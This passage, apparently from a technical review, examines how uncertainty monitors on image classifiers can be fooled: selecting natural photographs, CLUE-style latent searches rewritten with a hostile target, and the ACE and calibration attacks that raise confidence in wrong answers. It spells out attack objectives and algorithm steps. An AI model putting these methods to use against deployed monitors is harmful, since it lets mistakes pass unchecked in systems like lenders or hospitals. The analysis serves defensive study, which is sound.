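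Patel and colleagues mainly measured calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. They sorted the test images by confidence, split them into equal-sized groups and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 for two networks, DenseNet and Wide ResNet (WRN). The last two columns show how often a CIFAR-10 image received higher confidence than an unfamiliar photograph of a house number.

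| Training | Calibration error, DenseNet | Calibration error, WRN | Accuracy, DenseNet | Accuracy, WRN | Unfamiliar images, DenseNet | Unfamiliar images, WRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 0.032 | 0.034 | 92.8% | 91.6% | 91% | 90% |
| OMADA | 0.014 | 0.021 | 94.5% | 95.8% | 93% | 92% |
| OMADA, each image given a single label | 0.006 | 0.017 | 93.7% | 95.2% | 89% | 92% |
| OMADA, favouring ambiguous images | 0.027 | 0.021 | 95.0% | 96.0% | 97% | 98% |

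OMADA improved both calibration and accuracy. Surprisingly, calibration was best when each generated image had only its most probable label, so the borderline images seem to matter more for calibration than the mixed labels do.

On CIFAR-100, OMADA reduced calibration error by a factor of up to 9.8 compared with standard training, and by a factor of up to three compared with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant chosen on held-out data. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling of an ordinary network mostly gave better calibration than OMADA alone.

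Better calibration makes a monitor more useful on ordinary inputs, but it describes average behavior and gives little protection against an attacker. A perfectly calibrated network is still wrong on 1% of the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.99, and an attacker can search for those. Patel and colleagues' main experiments used ordinary and unfamiliar images, with no attacks on the trained networks. OMADA also trains the network to be uncertain only at the latent classifier's boundaries. If that classifier confidently assigns an image to the wrong class, nothing in the method makes the final network less certain about it.

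### Attacks anchored to the manifold

Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, use the manifold to make attacks transfer from one network to another. They argue that different networks' class boundaries are more similar near the manifold than far from it. An attack that leaves the manifold would then exploit quirks of the network it was prepared on and fail against others.

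At each step, their method passes the altered image through an "anchoring" operation before computing the gradient, to suppress changes that don't resemble real image content. It also learns a better starting point for the attack by testing it on slightly varied copies of the network used to prepare the attack. They prepared attacks on a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, from 5,000 photographs and tried them on 12 other networks. The method raised the average success rate of 16 existing attacks and combinations of attacks from 22.52% to 39.28%, and that of plain PGD from 15.2% to 28.6%. Anchoring alone raised PGD to 20.2%, and the learned starting point alone raised it to 20.0%.

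These numbers matter to anyone who hopes to protect a model by keeping it private, but they are weak evidence about attacks on the manifold. The default anchoring operation just resizes the image, which removes fine detail and might help attacks transfer for reasons unrelated to the manifold. The method also uses the anchored image only to compute gradients. It sends the other networks the original image plus the accumulated change, and nothing forces that combined image onto the manifold. A stronger anchor based on an image-generating model raised the success rate by another four or five percentage points, which fits the researchers' explanation better, but it needed much more computation. Liu and colleagues report how often attacks succeeded but not how confident the fooled networks were.

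### Photographs that networks get wrong

Images made using decoders or anchoring may still be unrealistic. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *Natural Adversarial Examples* by using unaltered photographs. Their test set, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 photographs from 200 classes of ImageNet, a large collection widely used to train image classifiers. They chose classes different enough that confusing them would be a serious mistake.

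They downloaded labelled photographs from sites such as Flickr and the wildlife site iNaturalist. They then ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each photograph and discarded it if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. To keep the errors varied, they allowed each confusion, such as mistaking a lynx for a Persian cat, at most 15 times. They then checked the remaining photographs by eye and kept clear ones that showed a single class. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs. A first filter left 8,925, and they picked 80 from a shortlist of 1,452.

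A ResNeXt-50, a related network that was not used to select the images, correctly classified 89.2% of ordinary test images from these classes but only 1.3% of ImageNet-A. Training it on norm-bounded attacks barely improved its accuracy on ImageNet-A and lowered its accuracy on ordinary images to 81.9%. In a later comparison, accuracy on ImageNet-A was 2.2% for a ResNet-50, 6.1% for the deeper ResNet-152 and 28.2% for DeiT-base, a transformer.

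All these networks date from early 2021 or before, and newer ones trained on much more data should do far better on ImageNet-A. But a high score would not make a new network safe from this method. The ImageNet-A photographs were chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, and an attacker would choose new photographs that the new network misclassifies.

A monitor can't do much with a network that is wrong this often. If it accepted only the tenth of ImageNet-A on which the ResNet-50 is most confident, at most 22% of the accepted answers would be right, even if that tenth contained every correct answer. In practice a designer would set the threshold on ordinary photographs, so the monitor's usefulness depends on how many ImageNet-A photographs would pass that threshold.

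Hendrycks and colleagues measured uncertainty in two ways, neither of which answers this directly. The first is the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy. For a network with an accuracy of about 2%, nearly all of its confidence counts as error. The second is accuracy on the ImageNet-A images the network is most confident about, averaged over different fractions of the dataset. Both measures improved in larger networks and in networks with an added component that reweights internal features using information from the whole image.

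The selection rules required low confidence in the right class, but not high confidence in a wrong one. Some of the errors may therefore have low confidence and be rejected by a monitor, but others have high confidence. The ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a candle as a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although the photograph showed no pumpkin or carved face. In another error, a dragonfly was classified as a banana, presumably because of a yellow shovel nearby. These photographs are not borderline cases to a person, so they count against the argument that on-manifold errors lie near class boundaries.

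Malinin and Gales could reply that many of these photographs are unlike the training data. They distinguish the manifold of all natural images from the smaller part that a training set covers, and want a model to be uncertain outside that part. ImageNet-A contains more fog, poor focus and partly hidden objects than the usual test images. A model with good epistemic uncertainty might reject many of these photographs as unfamiliar, even though they are all real.

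### Selection as an attack

Choosing a photograph can be an attack even though the attacker changes nothing, because a monitor receives only the final input, and a chosen photograph can cause the same failure as an altered one. An unaltered photograph is certain to be a possible input, because a camera took it, and its true label can't have changed.

The number of images an attacker must test depends on how often the monitor accepts an error. With Geifman and El-Yaniv's monitor for CIFAR-10, which kept selective risk below 1%, about one image in 138 was misclassified but accepted. Someone able to test a few hundred labelled images could expect to find several such errors. The attacker needs a guided search only when accepted errors are extremely rare, as on the spheres, because random selection is then impractical.

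An attacker may not need access to the deployed model, though it helps. DenseNet-121 wasn't used to select the images in ImageNet-A, but its accuracy on them was also only 2.2%. An attacker could therefore collect images that a public network misclassifies and try them on another model, although the accuracy figures don't show how often that model would also be confident in its wrong answers.

Finding an unaltered photograph that fools the model is harder when the attacker needs a particular object to be misread, but the attacker can often choose the moment or the viewpoint. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the predicted class changed erratically across successive pictures of a swimming alligator. The wrong predictions for such pictures included cliff, lynx and fox squirrel.

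### A contest that forbade confident mistakes

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could use any image, including an unaltered photograph, against models that had to tell birds from bicycles. A model could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and defenders could use any mechanism to choose the answer, so an uncertainty monitor would have been allowed.

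The rules allowed a model to abstain on every adversarial image, but a single confident mistake would break the defence. They also required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images, so that defenders couldn't abstain on everything. Attackers would have the model's code and weights, and the first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money.

An attack counted only if every human judge agreed that the image clearly showed a bird or a bicycle and the model gave the other answer. The contest would therefore have been a good test of Malinin and Gales's argument. If all errors on realistic images were borderline cases, judges would disagree about those images and the attacks would not count. A defender could then win by abstaining on images near the class boundary and on images unlike the training data.

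Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up for their proposed contest with three fixed attacks, two that changed pixels and one that shifted and rotated the image. They expected many defences to pass the warm-up by fitting those attacks without resisting others. They also noted that existing models often made blatant errors with high confidence, so trusting a model only when it was very certain was not yet a defence. The paper contains no contest results.

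## Searching a generative model for inputs that make a network more certain

Stutz and colleagues searched a generative model for images that a network gets wrong, and stopped as soon as the label changed. Antorán and colleagues used a similar search to find inputs that make a Bayesian network more certain. They built their method, Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), to explain a model's uncertainty to its users. When a monitor rejects an input, CLUE looks for a small, realistic change that would make the network certain, which shows which features caused the uncertainty. For example, CLUE redrew the lower part of one misshapen digit. Someone could use almost the same search to get a rejected input accepted.

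### The search

CLUE looks for a latent position z that minimises

H(dec(z)) + λ · ‖dec(z) − x₀‖₁

where x₀ is the original input, dec is the decoder and H is the network's uncertainty about the decoded input. For classification, H is predictive entropy. The second term adds up the absolute changes to all the features or pixels, which favours changing only a few of them, and λ sets how much a change costs. The search works as follows:

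1. Encode the original input to get a starting position z.
2. Decode z into an input.
3. Measure the Bayesian network's uncertainty about this input and add the cost of the change.
4. Follow the gradient back through the network and the decoder, and move z so that the total falls.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to 35 times, stopping early if the total has almost stopped falling, and decode the final z.

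For MNIST, the latent space had 20 dimensions, and the network averaged its predictions over 300 sets of weights sampled with a variant of HMC. Antorán and colleagues ran CLUE only on test inputs above an uncertainty threshold, roughly the most uncertain fifth, so each search started from an input that a monitor would reject. In rare cases, CLUE failed to lower the uncertainty significantly.

This objective does not use the correct class. An optional term penalises moving away from the network's original prediction, but the main experiments left it out.

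The alternative, a step along the gradient of the uncertainty in pixel space, tends to give noisy-looking images. The average of such steps over the whole MNIST test set looked like white noise. One such step lowered the network's entropy by 0.60 on average, compared with 0.63 for CLUE, so a monitor that used only entropy could hardly have distinguished the two methods. But the images it produced were farther from the nearest training image, at a distance of 6.9 compared with 4.4 for CLUE.

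CLUE's advantage did not hold on every dataset. On records of credit-card customers, the gradient step lowered entropy more than CLUE did (0.22 against 0.15) and also ended closer to the training data. The comparison is also not quite fair, because CLUE takes many steps and the gradient method takes one.

### A second generative model as the true source

A digit may be close to the training data without having become easier to read. To test whether CLUE makes inputs less ambiguous, Antorán and colleagues needed to know the true probability of each label for any input, so they made their own data. They trained a generative model on a real dataset to produce inputs and labels together, then treated it as the true source. They used artificial data from this model to train a Bayesian network and CLUE's encoder and decoder. Then they drew new inputs, ran CLUE on the uncertain ones, and used the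 source model to compute the true label probabilities before and after the change.

For aleatoric uncertainty, they measured how far the true entropy fell, or the true variance for numerical predictions. Epistemic uncertainty depends on what the network has learned, so it has no true value to compare with. They instead measured how far the network's prediction error fell, treating the source model's most probable label for the changed input as correct. A method that merely exploits a flaw in the network should do badly on both measures, because the source model doesn't share the flaw.

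The five datasets covered law students' academic performance (LSAT), criminal reoffending (COMPAS), wine quality, credit default and handwritten digits (MNIST). The researchers compared CLUE with the gradient step and with a masking method that replaces selected features with values a generative model predicts from the rest.

They scored each method on how much uncertainty it truly removed and how far it moved the input. They measured that distance in two ways, by the size of the change and by how much less probable the input became under the source model. The table gives the scores based on the second measure, rounded to two decimals. Zero is the best score, and a method that leaves every input unchanged would score 0.71.

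| Dataset (number of inputs) | Gradient step, true ambiguity | Gradient step, error | Masking, true ambiguity | Masking, error | CLUE, true ambiguity | CLUE, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT (4) | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| COMPAS (7) | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| Wine (11) | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Credit (23) | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
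| MNIST (784) | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

On MNIST, the gradient step could make the network much more certain, but it barely made the digits clearer, so it was hardly better than doing nothing. CLUE's score of 0.15 means it achieved at least 79% of the largest reduction in true ambiguity that CLUE or masking reached at any setting. When the researchers scored the size of the change instead, CLUE got 0.27 for ambiguity and 0.26 for error on MNIST, again the best scores of the three methods.

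The results were weaker on the smaller datasets. Antorán and colleagues write that CLUE did best in eight of the ten comparisons in their table, but the table has only six clear wins and a three-way tie on COMPAS, where no method reduced the network's error.

The test probably favors CLUE somewhat. The source model and CLUE's decoder are both variational autoencoders, a type of generative model, so the decoder may fit the artificial data better than it would fit real photographs. The researchers reply that the masking method would benefit equally because it also uses a generative model, but the gradient step uses none. The scores are also averages, so they don't show how often the network became confident about an individual digit that was no clearer than before.

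### Warranted and unwarranted confidence

The evaluation suggests that a rise in confidence is warranted only when the input's true ambiguity also falls, a distinction that matters for any monitor.

For example, a handwritten digit with a half-closed top could be a 4 or a 9. The probabilities in this table are illustrative, and the entropies are in bits.

| Version of the digit | True probability of 4 and 9 | Network's probability of 4 and 9 | True entropy | Network's entropy |
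|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top closed, a clear 9 | 0.02 and 0.98 | 0.02 and 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Top still half closed | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.02 and 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Top opened, a clear 4 | 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.02 and 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

A monitor would reject the original but accept all three changed versions, because the network gives the same output for all three. The answer "9" is wrong 2% of the time for the version with a closed top, half the time for the one whose top is still half closed, and 98% of the time for the one with an open top.

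The clear 4 shows that the distinction needs another condition. Its true ambiguity has fallen, but the network has become confident in the wrong digit. The fall in true entropy alone would make this look like a success, but the network's error would reveal the mistake. A rise in confidence is therefore warranted only if the network also favours the class that has really become more probable.

When a network is uncertain because it lacks knowledge, its error matters more than the ambiguity of the input. In a small study, Antorán and colleagues took sevens with a dash through the stem out of the MNIST training data, which left the network uncertain about dashed sevens, although people read them easily. If CLUE removed the dash, the network would have good reason to be more confident, because it had seen plenty of plain sevens, but the true ambiguity would have been low even before the change.

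The researchers also tested whether CLUE helps people predict when a network will be certain. They showed machine-learning graduate students one example that the network was uncertain about and one that it was certain about, and asked whether it would be certain about a third. The survey had four versions, one for each way of choosing the certain example. Each version had ten participants and 18 questions, nine on LSAT and nine on COMPAS. Participants were right 82% of the time when CLUE produced the certain example, 62% when a person chose a similar real example, about the same when a real example was chosen at random, and 53% when the example came from the gradient step.

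CLUE's advantage came from the cases where the network was certain. Participants recognised 71% of those with CLUE and 38% with the human-chosen examples, while every version scored above 90% on the uncertain cases. In the study with dashed sevens, five students who saw CLUE's changes scored 88%, compared with 67% for five who did not, a large effect in small groups. The students learned what makes a network confident, which is useful to both honest users and attackers, but they were not asked whether the confidence was justified.

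### Several confident versions of one digit

CLUE returns one changed input, but a rejected input may have many confident versions nearby. In *δ-CLUE*, Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021) looked for them by starting the search from many places and keeping it within a distance δ of the original in latent space. They ran 100 searches for each of the eight most uncertain MNIST test digits, with values of δ from 0.5 to 3.5.

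With a small δ, the confident versions of a digit usually belonged to a single class, and nearly all of them lay at the edge of the permitted region, so the network would have become still more certain farther out. As δ grew, the searches reached more classes and lower uncertainty, but the changes were larger. For one digit, most of the good solutions were 7s and 9s. The searches found a 2 only late, and never a 1, 3 or 6. They also found different styles of the same digit.

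Ley and colleagues distinguish these changes from adversarial examples, which are nearby points that change the predicted label, but many of their own results change the predicted label too. For a monitor, it matters whether the true label also changes, and here the class names came from the network itself. Turning an unclear digit into a clear 7 and also into a clear 9 is harmless if people agree with both readings.

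*Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021), by the same researchers, found many of these solutions redundant and added a term that rewards variety. It also replaced the search with a single shift in latent space, learned once and applied to every uncertain 4. The network classified 98% of the shifted digits as 4s, compared with 87% of those changed by ordinary CLUE. These percentages don't show whether the other 13% of the CLUE digits became real examples of other digits or the network misread them.

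The shift was about 200 times faster than CLUE and nearly as effective. Learning the simplest version requires only a generative model and two groups of images, those the network is certain about and those it isn't. An attacker could therefore sort images by whether a monitor accepts or rejects them and learn a shift from the two groups, without access to the network's gradients. However, this shift was meant to produce clear 4s, and the experiment did not test one meant to produce confident errors.

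### The same search with a hostile goal

CLUE's objective is satisfied by any confident answer, including the right one. An attacker who wants a wrong answer accepted has to add two things. The first is a wrong target class t, which gives an objective such as

H(dec(z)) − α · log p(t | dec(z)) + λ · ‖dec(z) − x₀‖₁

where p is the network's averaged prediction and α sets how strongly the search favours the target. As p(t) approaches 1, entropy falls to zero anyway, so the entropy term helps mainly when the attacker doesn't care which wrong class the network chooses.

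The attacker must also keep the true label from changing, which Stutz and colleagues found difficult on real images. If an artificial source model generated the data, an experimenter could enforce this condition exactly. Antorán and colleagues had everything needed to search for confident errors this way, but they used the source model to judge explanations instead.

Researchers who work on explanations recognise that explaining a model and attacking it are closely related problems. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses the same gradient search in latent space to do both. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that a search for a small change that gives a desired prediction can become an ordinary adversarial attack, because an adversarial image often meets both requirements.

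Some of the CLUE results suggest that the generative model limits exploitation. On MNIST, the rise in confidence came with a real fall in ambiguity and error, unlike the rise from the gradient step. In another test, Antorán and colleagues switched on the term that keeps the prediction close to the original one. At some settings, the network then made fewer errors on the changed digits than on the originals, so the search tended to move digits towards their true class. *Probing Network Decisions* (2025) reports a similar effect with a different method, which trains a second network to predict whether a classifier is right. Misclassified inputs were changed until this second network predicted that the classifier would be correct, and the classifier's accuracy on them improved by about 87%.

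Geometry also gives some reason to expect protection. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) points out that an attack confined to a generator's outputs can search no more dimensions than the latent space has. For CLUE on MNIST, that means 20 instead of 784. The paper treats this as a limitation for the attacker and partly removes it by adding the difference between two generated images to the original. This doubles the number of dimensions but no longer guarantees that the generator could produce the result.

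These results don't establish what a determined attacker could do. CLUE stops at a nearby region where the network is confident, and in a well-trained network that confidence is usually justified. An attacker can repeat the search and keep only the inputs for which it isn't. If the network's confidence were unwarranted for one in a hundred of the inputs CLUE produced, the average results would still look excellent, but 100 independent searches would find at least one such input 63% of the time. An attacker who searched directly for errors would need fewer searches.

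The search's result also depends on how the network's uncertainty is estimated. Antorán and colleagues found that the gaps between clusters of digits in latent space decode into poor images, and that their network was uncertain about these images. CLUE avoids the gaps because it searches for inputs that make the network more certain. With a dropout network, the same search might lead to holes like those Gal and Smith found, where the network is certain about meaningless images. Even without a search, a decoder that is too simple raises confidence by smoothing away the unusual features that made the network uncertain.

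### Later measurements

Recent methods for generating explanations have come closer to the attacker's objective. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) looks for a plausible input that a Bayesian model assigns to a chosen class with high average probability and little disagreement between its members. In one example, the prediction stayed well above the required threshold after the model was retrained with 5% more data. This helps someone who wants lasting advice on how to get a loan, but a misclassified input with the same properties would pass most uncertainty monitors and might continue to do so after the model is updated. The method does not require the true label to stay the same, so it doesn't show whether such errors exist.

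*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) treats epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty as separate targets. Its search raises the probability of the desired class while lowering epistemic uncertainty around the input, and once that probability reaches 0.5, it lowers aleatoric uncertainty too. The paper compares this search with CLUE and three other methods on nine tabular datasets, on some of which CLUE failed to find any input of the desired class. The version of the search based on uncertainty alone did poorly on a measure of plausibility, but adding a distance penalty largely fixed this. The paper uses low epistemic uncertainty as a sign that an input lies near the data manifold. This is reasonable when the search is used honestly to explain a prediction, but it can't serve as a check against someone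 who is manipulating epistemic uncertainty.

Human judgements offer another way to tell whether confidence is warranted. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, 2025) used a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, to make digits that two classifiers classify differently. One classifier might label an image 4 and the other 9, each with a confidence above 0.9. Another network, trained on people's judgements, removed images that didn't look like digits. The researchers then asked people which digit they saw. The final dataset, which also includes images designed to make a single classifier uncertain, has 19,943 images and answers from 246 participants.

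People chose the digit that a classifier had been steered towards close to 60% of the time for two convolutional networks, about 30% for a vision transformer and a simple multi-layer network, and about 20% for logistic regression. Low agreement is partly due to the design, because two classifiers that give different answers can't both be right. The differences between classifiers are therefore more informative than the rates themselves. Test accuracy was a poor guide to whether confidence on these images was warranted. The simple network and one of the convolutional networks had almost the same accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits (98.3% and 98.2%), yet people agreed with the convolutional network about twice as often.

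That convolutional network's entropy also barely correlated with how much people disagreed about an image (rank correlation 0.08). After Wei and colleagues trained it further on people's answers, the correlation rose to 0.74, and its accuracy on MNIST improved slightly. So a network can learn which images people find ambiguous, at least when the new images come from the same generator. The pair 4 and 9 was among the most ambiguous. For more than 35% of the images made for that pair, at least a tenth of people chose 4 and at least a tenth chose 9.

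These images show unwarranted confidence in single networks, but a monitor that averaged the two classifiers would detect their disagreement. Someone attacking a Bayesian network would have to make all its members predict the same wrong digit. Arce and colleagues attacked the averaged prediction of a small Bayesian network trained on digits, and lowered its entropy on pictures of letters until it was almost as certain about them as about digits. But their attack changed pixels directly, without a generative model to keep the images realistic.

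A generative model doesn't guarantee realism either. In *SCOOTER* (2025), 346 people judged images from six attacks that could make large changes, three of them based on diffusion models. People noticed the changes from all six. An image can look altered and still have an obvious true label, so such attacks could fool a monitor that no person supervises. They are weaker evidence about confident errors on the data manifold, because the changes people noticed may also have moved the images off it.

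## Raising confidence in a mistake the model already makes

An attacker can also start from a real photograph that the model already misclassifies. If the model's confidence is low, a monitor will still reject the photograph, so the attacker has to raise the confidence without correcting the answer. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) showed that tiny changes to the pixels can do this. Its Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE) raises a model's confidence in its wrong answers and lowers it in its right ones, without changing any predicted label.

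### The algorithm

ACE treats each image separately:

1. Get the model's predicted label and compare it with the true label.
2. Work out, for each colour value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the model's confidence in the predicted label.
3. If the prediction is wrong, move every value by ε in the direction that raises confidence. If it is right, move every value by ε in the direction that lowers confidence.
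4. If this changes the predicted label, halve ε and try again, up to 15 times. If the label still changes, keep the original image.

An attacker with full access computes the directions in step 2 on the model itself. An attacker who can see only the model's predicted labels computes them on an ensemble of other networks.

ACE needs smaller changes than an attack that flips the label. To defeat a monitor, a label-flipping attack has to push the input well past the decision boundary, whereas ACE starts with an input the model already misclassifies. With two classes, going from 0.9 confidence in the right class to 0.9 in the wrong one changes the gap between the logits by 4.4, while raising confidence in a mistake from 0.6 to 0.9 changes it by 1.8. ACE can also succeed partially, since raising the confidence of even one wrong answer above that of one right answer makes the model's confidence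 less useful.

The attacker has to know which of the model's answers are wrong to decide whether to raise or lower its confidence in each one. Galil and El-Yaniv admit that this makes large attacks difficult, but suggest using labels from another accurate model in place of the true ones. Some attackers may not care which answers are wrong. For example, someone who wanted to bankrupt a lender could raise its model's confidence in every approval and lower it in every refusal.

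### The area under the risk-coverage curve

Galil and El-Yaniv mainly measured the damage by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all possible thresholds. To calculate it, one sorts the test inputs by confidence, finds the error rate among the k most confident for every k from 1 to n, and averages the n results:

AURC = (1/n) Σ_k (errors among the k most confident inputs) / k

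For example, suppose a model gets one of five images wrong. If the mistake has the lowest confidence, the five error rates are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1/5, and the area is 0.04. If it has the highest confidence, the rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, and the area is 0.46. The model's accuracy is 80% either way.

If confidence ranks the answers at random, the expected area equals the model's error rate e. If every wrong answer ranks above every right one, the area is about e(1 − ln e). The table gives both values for comparison with Galil and El-Yaniv's results on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. All areas in the table are multiplied by 1,000.

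| Model | No attack | Labels only, ε = 0.005 | Full access, ε = 0.0005 | Full access, ε = 0.005 | Random ranking | Worst ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.9 | 436.9 | 269.0 | 555.4 | 240 | 582 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 69.1 | 185.1 | 291.5 | 553.3 | 223 | 558 |
| MobileNetV2 | 89.7 | 236.9 | 377.3 | 624.8 | 282 | 638 |
| MobileNetV2, dropout sampling | 94.5 | 212.6 | 343.2 | 622.9 | 282 | 639 |
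| Ensemble of five ResNet50s | 63.8 | 279.1 | 154.8 | 523.3 | 224 | 559 |

With full access and ε = 0.005, the attack brought every model's confidence ranking close to the worst possible. EfficientNetB0 is wrong on 22% of the images, and under the attack, wrong answers made up almost all of the fifth it was most confident in.

An attacker who could see only labels did much better against ResNet50 than against the other single networks, probably because the ten networks used to compute the directions were also ResNet50s. The five-member ensemble shows the same effect. Its area rose to 279.1 when Galil and El-Yaniv prepared the attack on other ResNet50s, but only to 182.1 when they prepared it on different architectures. Keeping a model's architecture secret may therefore give some protection.

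The ensemble also resisted small changes better than a single network. At ε = 0.0005 with full access, the area was 269 for one ResNet50, 177 for an ensemble of three, 155 for five and 134 for ten. At ε = 0.005, most of this advantage had disappeared.

Dropout helped only slightly. The table uses predictive entropy for dropout, but variance between the dropout passes, a measure of epistemic uncertainty, did no better. With variance, the area for MobileNetV2 rose from 120 to 624. At ε = 0.005, the most effective attack on either measure targeted the softmax score of the network with dropout switched off, rather than the measure itself.

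Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a network with an extra output trained to accept or reject each input. They trained two versions on CIFAR-10. The VGG16 version accepted 77.8% of the images, and the attack raised the error rate among accepted images from 0.67% to 8.29%. This network misclassifies 6.46% of all images, so the rate would be 8.30% if the accepted images included every mistake. The attack therefore got nearly every mistake accepted. It raised the ResNet18 version's rate from 0.12% to 7.96%, which is also close to the maximum possible.

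### What a fixed threshold lets through

These results describe how a model ranks its answers by confidence. Even the SelectiveNet figures hold coverage constant, so the threshold shifts with the attacked scores. A deployed monitor normally has a fixed threshold, and only the half of ACE that raises confidence can move a mistake above it. The half that lowers confidence makes the monitor reject correct answers, which reduces coverage but lets no errors through.

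Selective risk can hide this difference. Take a monitor that accepts 8,000 images, 80 of them misclassified. If an attacker lowers confidence until the monitor rejects half of the right answers, 3,960 right and 80 wrong answers remain. Selective risk rises from 1% to about 2%, but the system still acts on the same 80 mistakes. The area under the risk-coverage curve has the same problem, so a large rise in it doesn't show how many more errors a deployed monitor would accept.

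An attack that never changes the model's predicted label can't create new mistakes. If an attacker raised the confidence of Geifman and El-Yaniv's CIFAR-10 network above their monitor's threshold on every image it misclassifies, the error rate among accepted images would rise from 0.92% to about 7.7%. That average error rate may be tolerable, but an attacker may need to get only one mistake past the monitor.

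If the monitor uses a fixed confidence threshold, the attacker doesn't need the true labels. Raising the model's confidence above the threshold on every input makes the monitor accept the mistakes along with the right answers.

### How close the images are to real ones

Galil and El-Yaniv measure colour on a scale from 0 to 1, but an ordinary 8-bit image file stores each colour value as a whole-number level from 0 to 255. A change of 0.005 on their scale is about 1.3 levels, far below the usual limit of 8, and a change of 0.0005 is about an eighth of a level.

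Saving the image could erase the smaller change. If the original pixel values are whole numbers, shifting each by an eighth of a level and then rounding restores the original image, so an attack this small works only if the attacker can send unrounded values to the model. A change of 1.3 levels would round to one level and survive. Rounding would erase it only if ACE had halved it at least twice, which should be rare for wrong answers because raising their confidence usually moves the input away from the decision boundary.

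ACE does not constrain the image to the data manifold, but it starts from a real photograph and changes it very little. To detect the change by distance alone, a check of manifold membership would have to locate the manifold to within about one grey level per colour value, or about an eighth of a level for the smaller change. An eighth of a level is finer than the precision of the image files, since rounding to whole levels typically introduces an error of about 0.3 levels. A decoder that reproduces a photograph slightly too smoothly already changes many pixels by more than this.

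So these images are off the manifold by a strict definition, but a distance check loose enough to accept ordinary camera noise and compression would accept them too. A detector could still look for the pattern of the change instead of its size because, unlike noise, the attack shifts every pixel in a coordinated way.

### Overconfidence and underconfidence attacks

Ledda and colleagues (2023) treated the two halves of ACE as separate attacks with different purposes. An overconfidence attack lowers the model's reported uncertainty, which damages the system's integrity because the system acts on answers that someone should have checked. An underconfidence attack raises the uncertainty, which damages availability because people have to check answers that were fine. For instance, an attacker could overload a hospital by making its software report high uncertainty for every patient.

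Both attacks solve the same problem with opposite signs:

minimise γ · U(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where U is the model's uncertainty, and γ is 1 for an overconfidence attack and −1 for an underconfidence attack. ACE uses the true label to choose the sign for each image.

Ledda and colleagues tested overconfidence attacks on CIFAR-10 against dropout networks and five-member ensembles. Their "stabilizing attack" raises the probability of whichever class the model already favours, so it needs no true labels and leaves accuracy unchanged. It was the most effective, lowering uncertainty more than an attack on the variance itself or one that pushed the image towards the most probable wrong class.

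Ledda and colleagues found deep ensembles the easiest to manipulate, whereas Galil and El-Yaniv found them more resilient than single networks. The comparisons were different, because Ledda and colleagues compared ensembles with dropout. They measured how far the uncertainty fell, using 150 steps and changes of up to 8 grey levels. With the largest changes, the variance fell to about 10⁻⁶ for ensembles and 10⁻⁴ for dropout. In Galil and El-Yaniv's tests, the advantage of ensembles had already shrunk at 1.3 levels, so it might well be absent at 8.

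### Calibration attacks

In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) studied attacks that keep the predicted label but make the model's confidence a poor match for its accuracy. They tested an overconfidence attack, an underconfidence attack, and a "maximum miscalibration" attack that raises and lowers confidence by the same rule as ACE. A fourth attack moves each score to a random target, so the scores look ordinary but mean little. They implemented the attacks in two ways, one using gradients and the other only querying the model.

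The overconfidence results give fairly direct evidence about fixed thresholds. On CIFAR-100, the query-based attack raised a ResNet-50's average confidence from 91.6% to 99.6%, although the network misclassified 11.9% of the images. Even if these mistakes accounted for the whole 0.4-point gap between the average and 100%, their own average confidence would be about 96%. At least three-fifths of them must have had a confidence above 90%, so a monitor with that threshold would have accepted most of the mistakes.

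Calibration error can miss this kind of failure. Before the attack, a vision transformer on the same data was underconfident, with 93.5% accuracy and 88.2% average confidence. The overconfidence attack raised its average confidence to 97.4%. Its calibration error improved from 0.064 to 0.043, even though the attack removed warnings that a monitor relies on.

Raising confidence was harder than lowering it. For images that started at about 90% confidence, lowering the ResNet-50's confidence by ten points took 8.5 queries on average, while raising it towards 100% took 36.5. For the vision transformer, lowering took 20 queries and raising took 884. The softmax partly explains the difference. With two classes, lowering confidence from 0.9 to 0.8 changes the logit gap by 0.8, but raising it to 0.99 changes the gap by 2.4. Arce and colleagues also found it harder to lower a Bayesian network's entropy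 than to raise it. This is mildly good news for monitors, because an attack has to raise confidence to get a mistake accepted.

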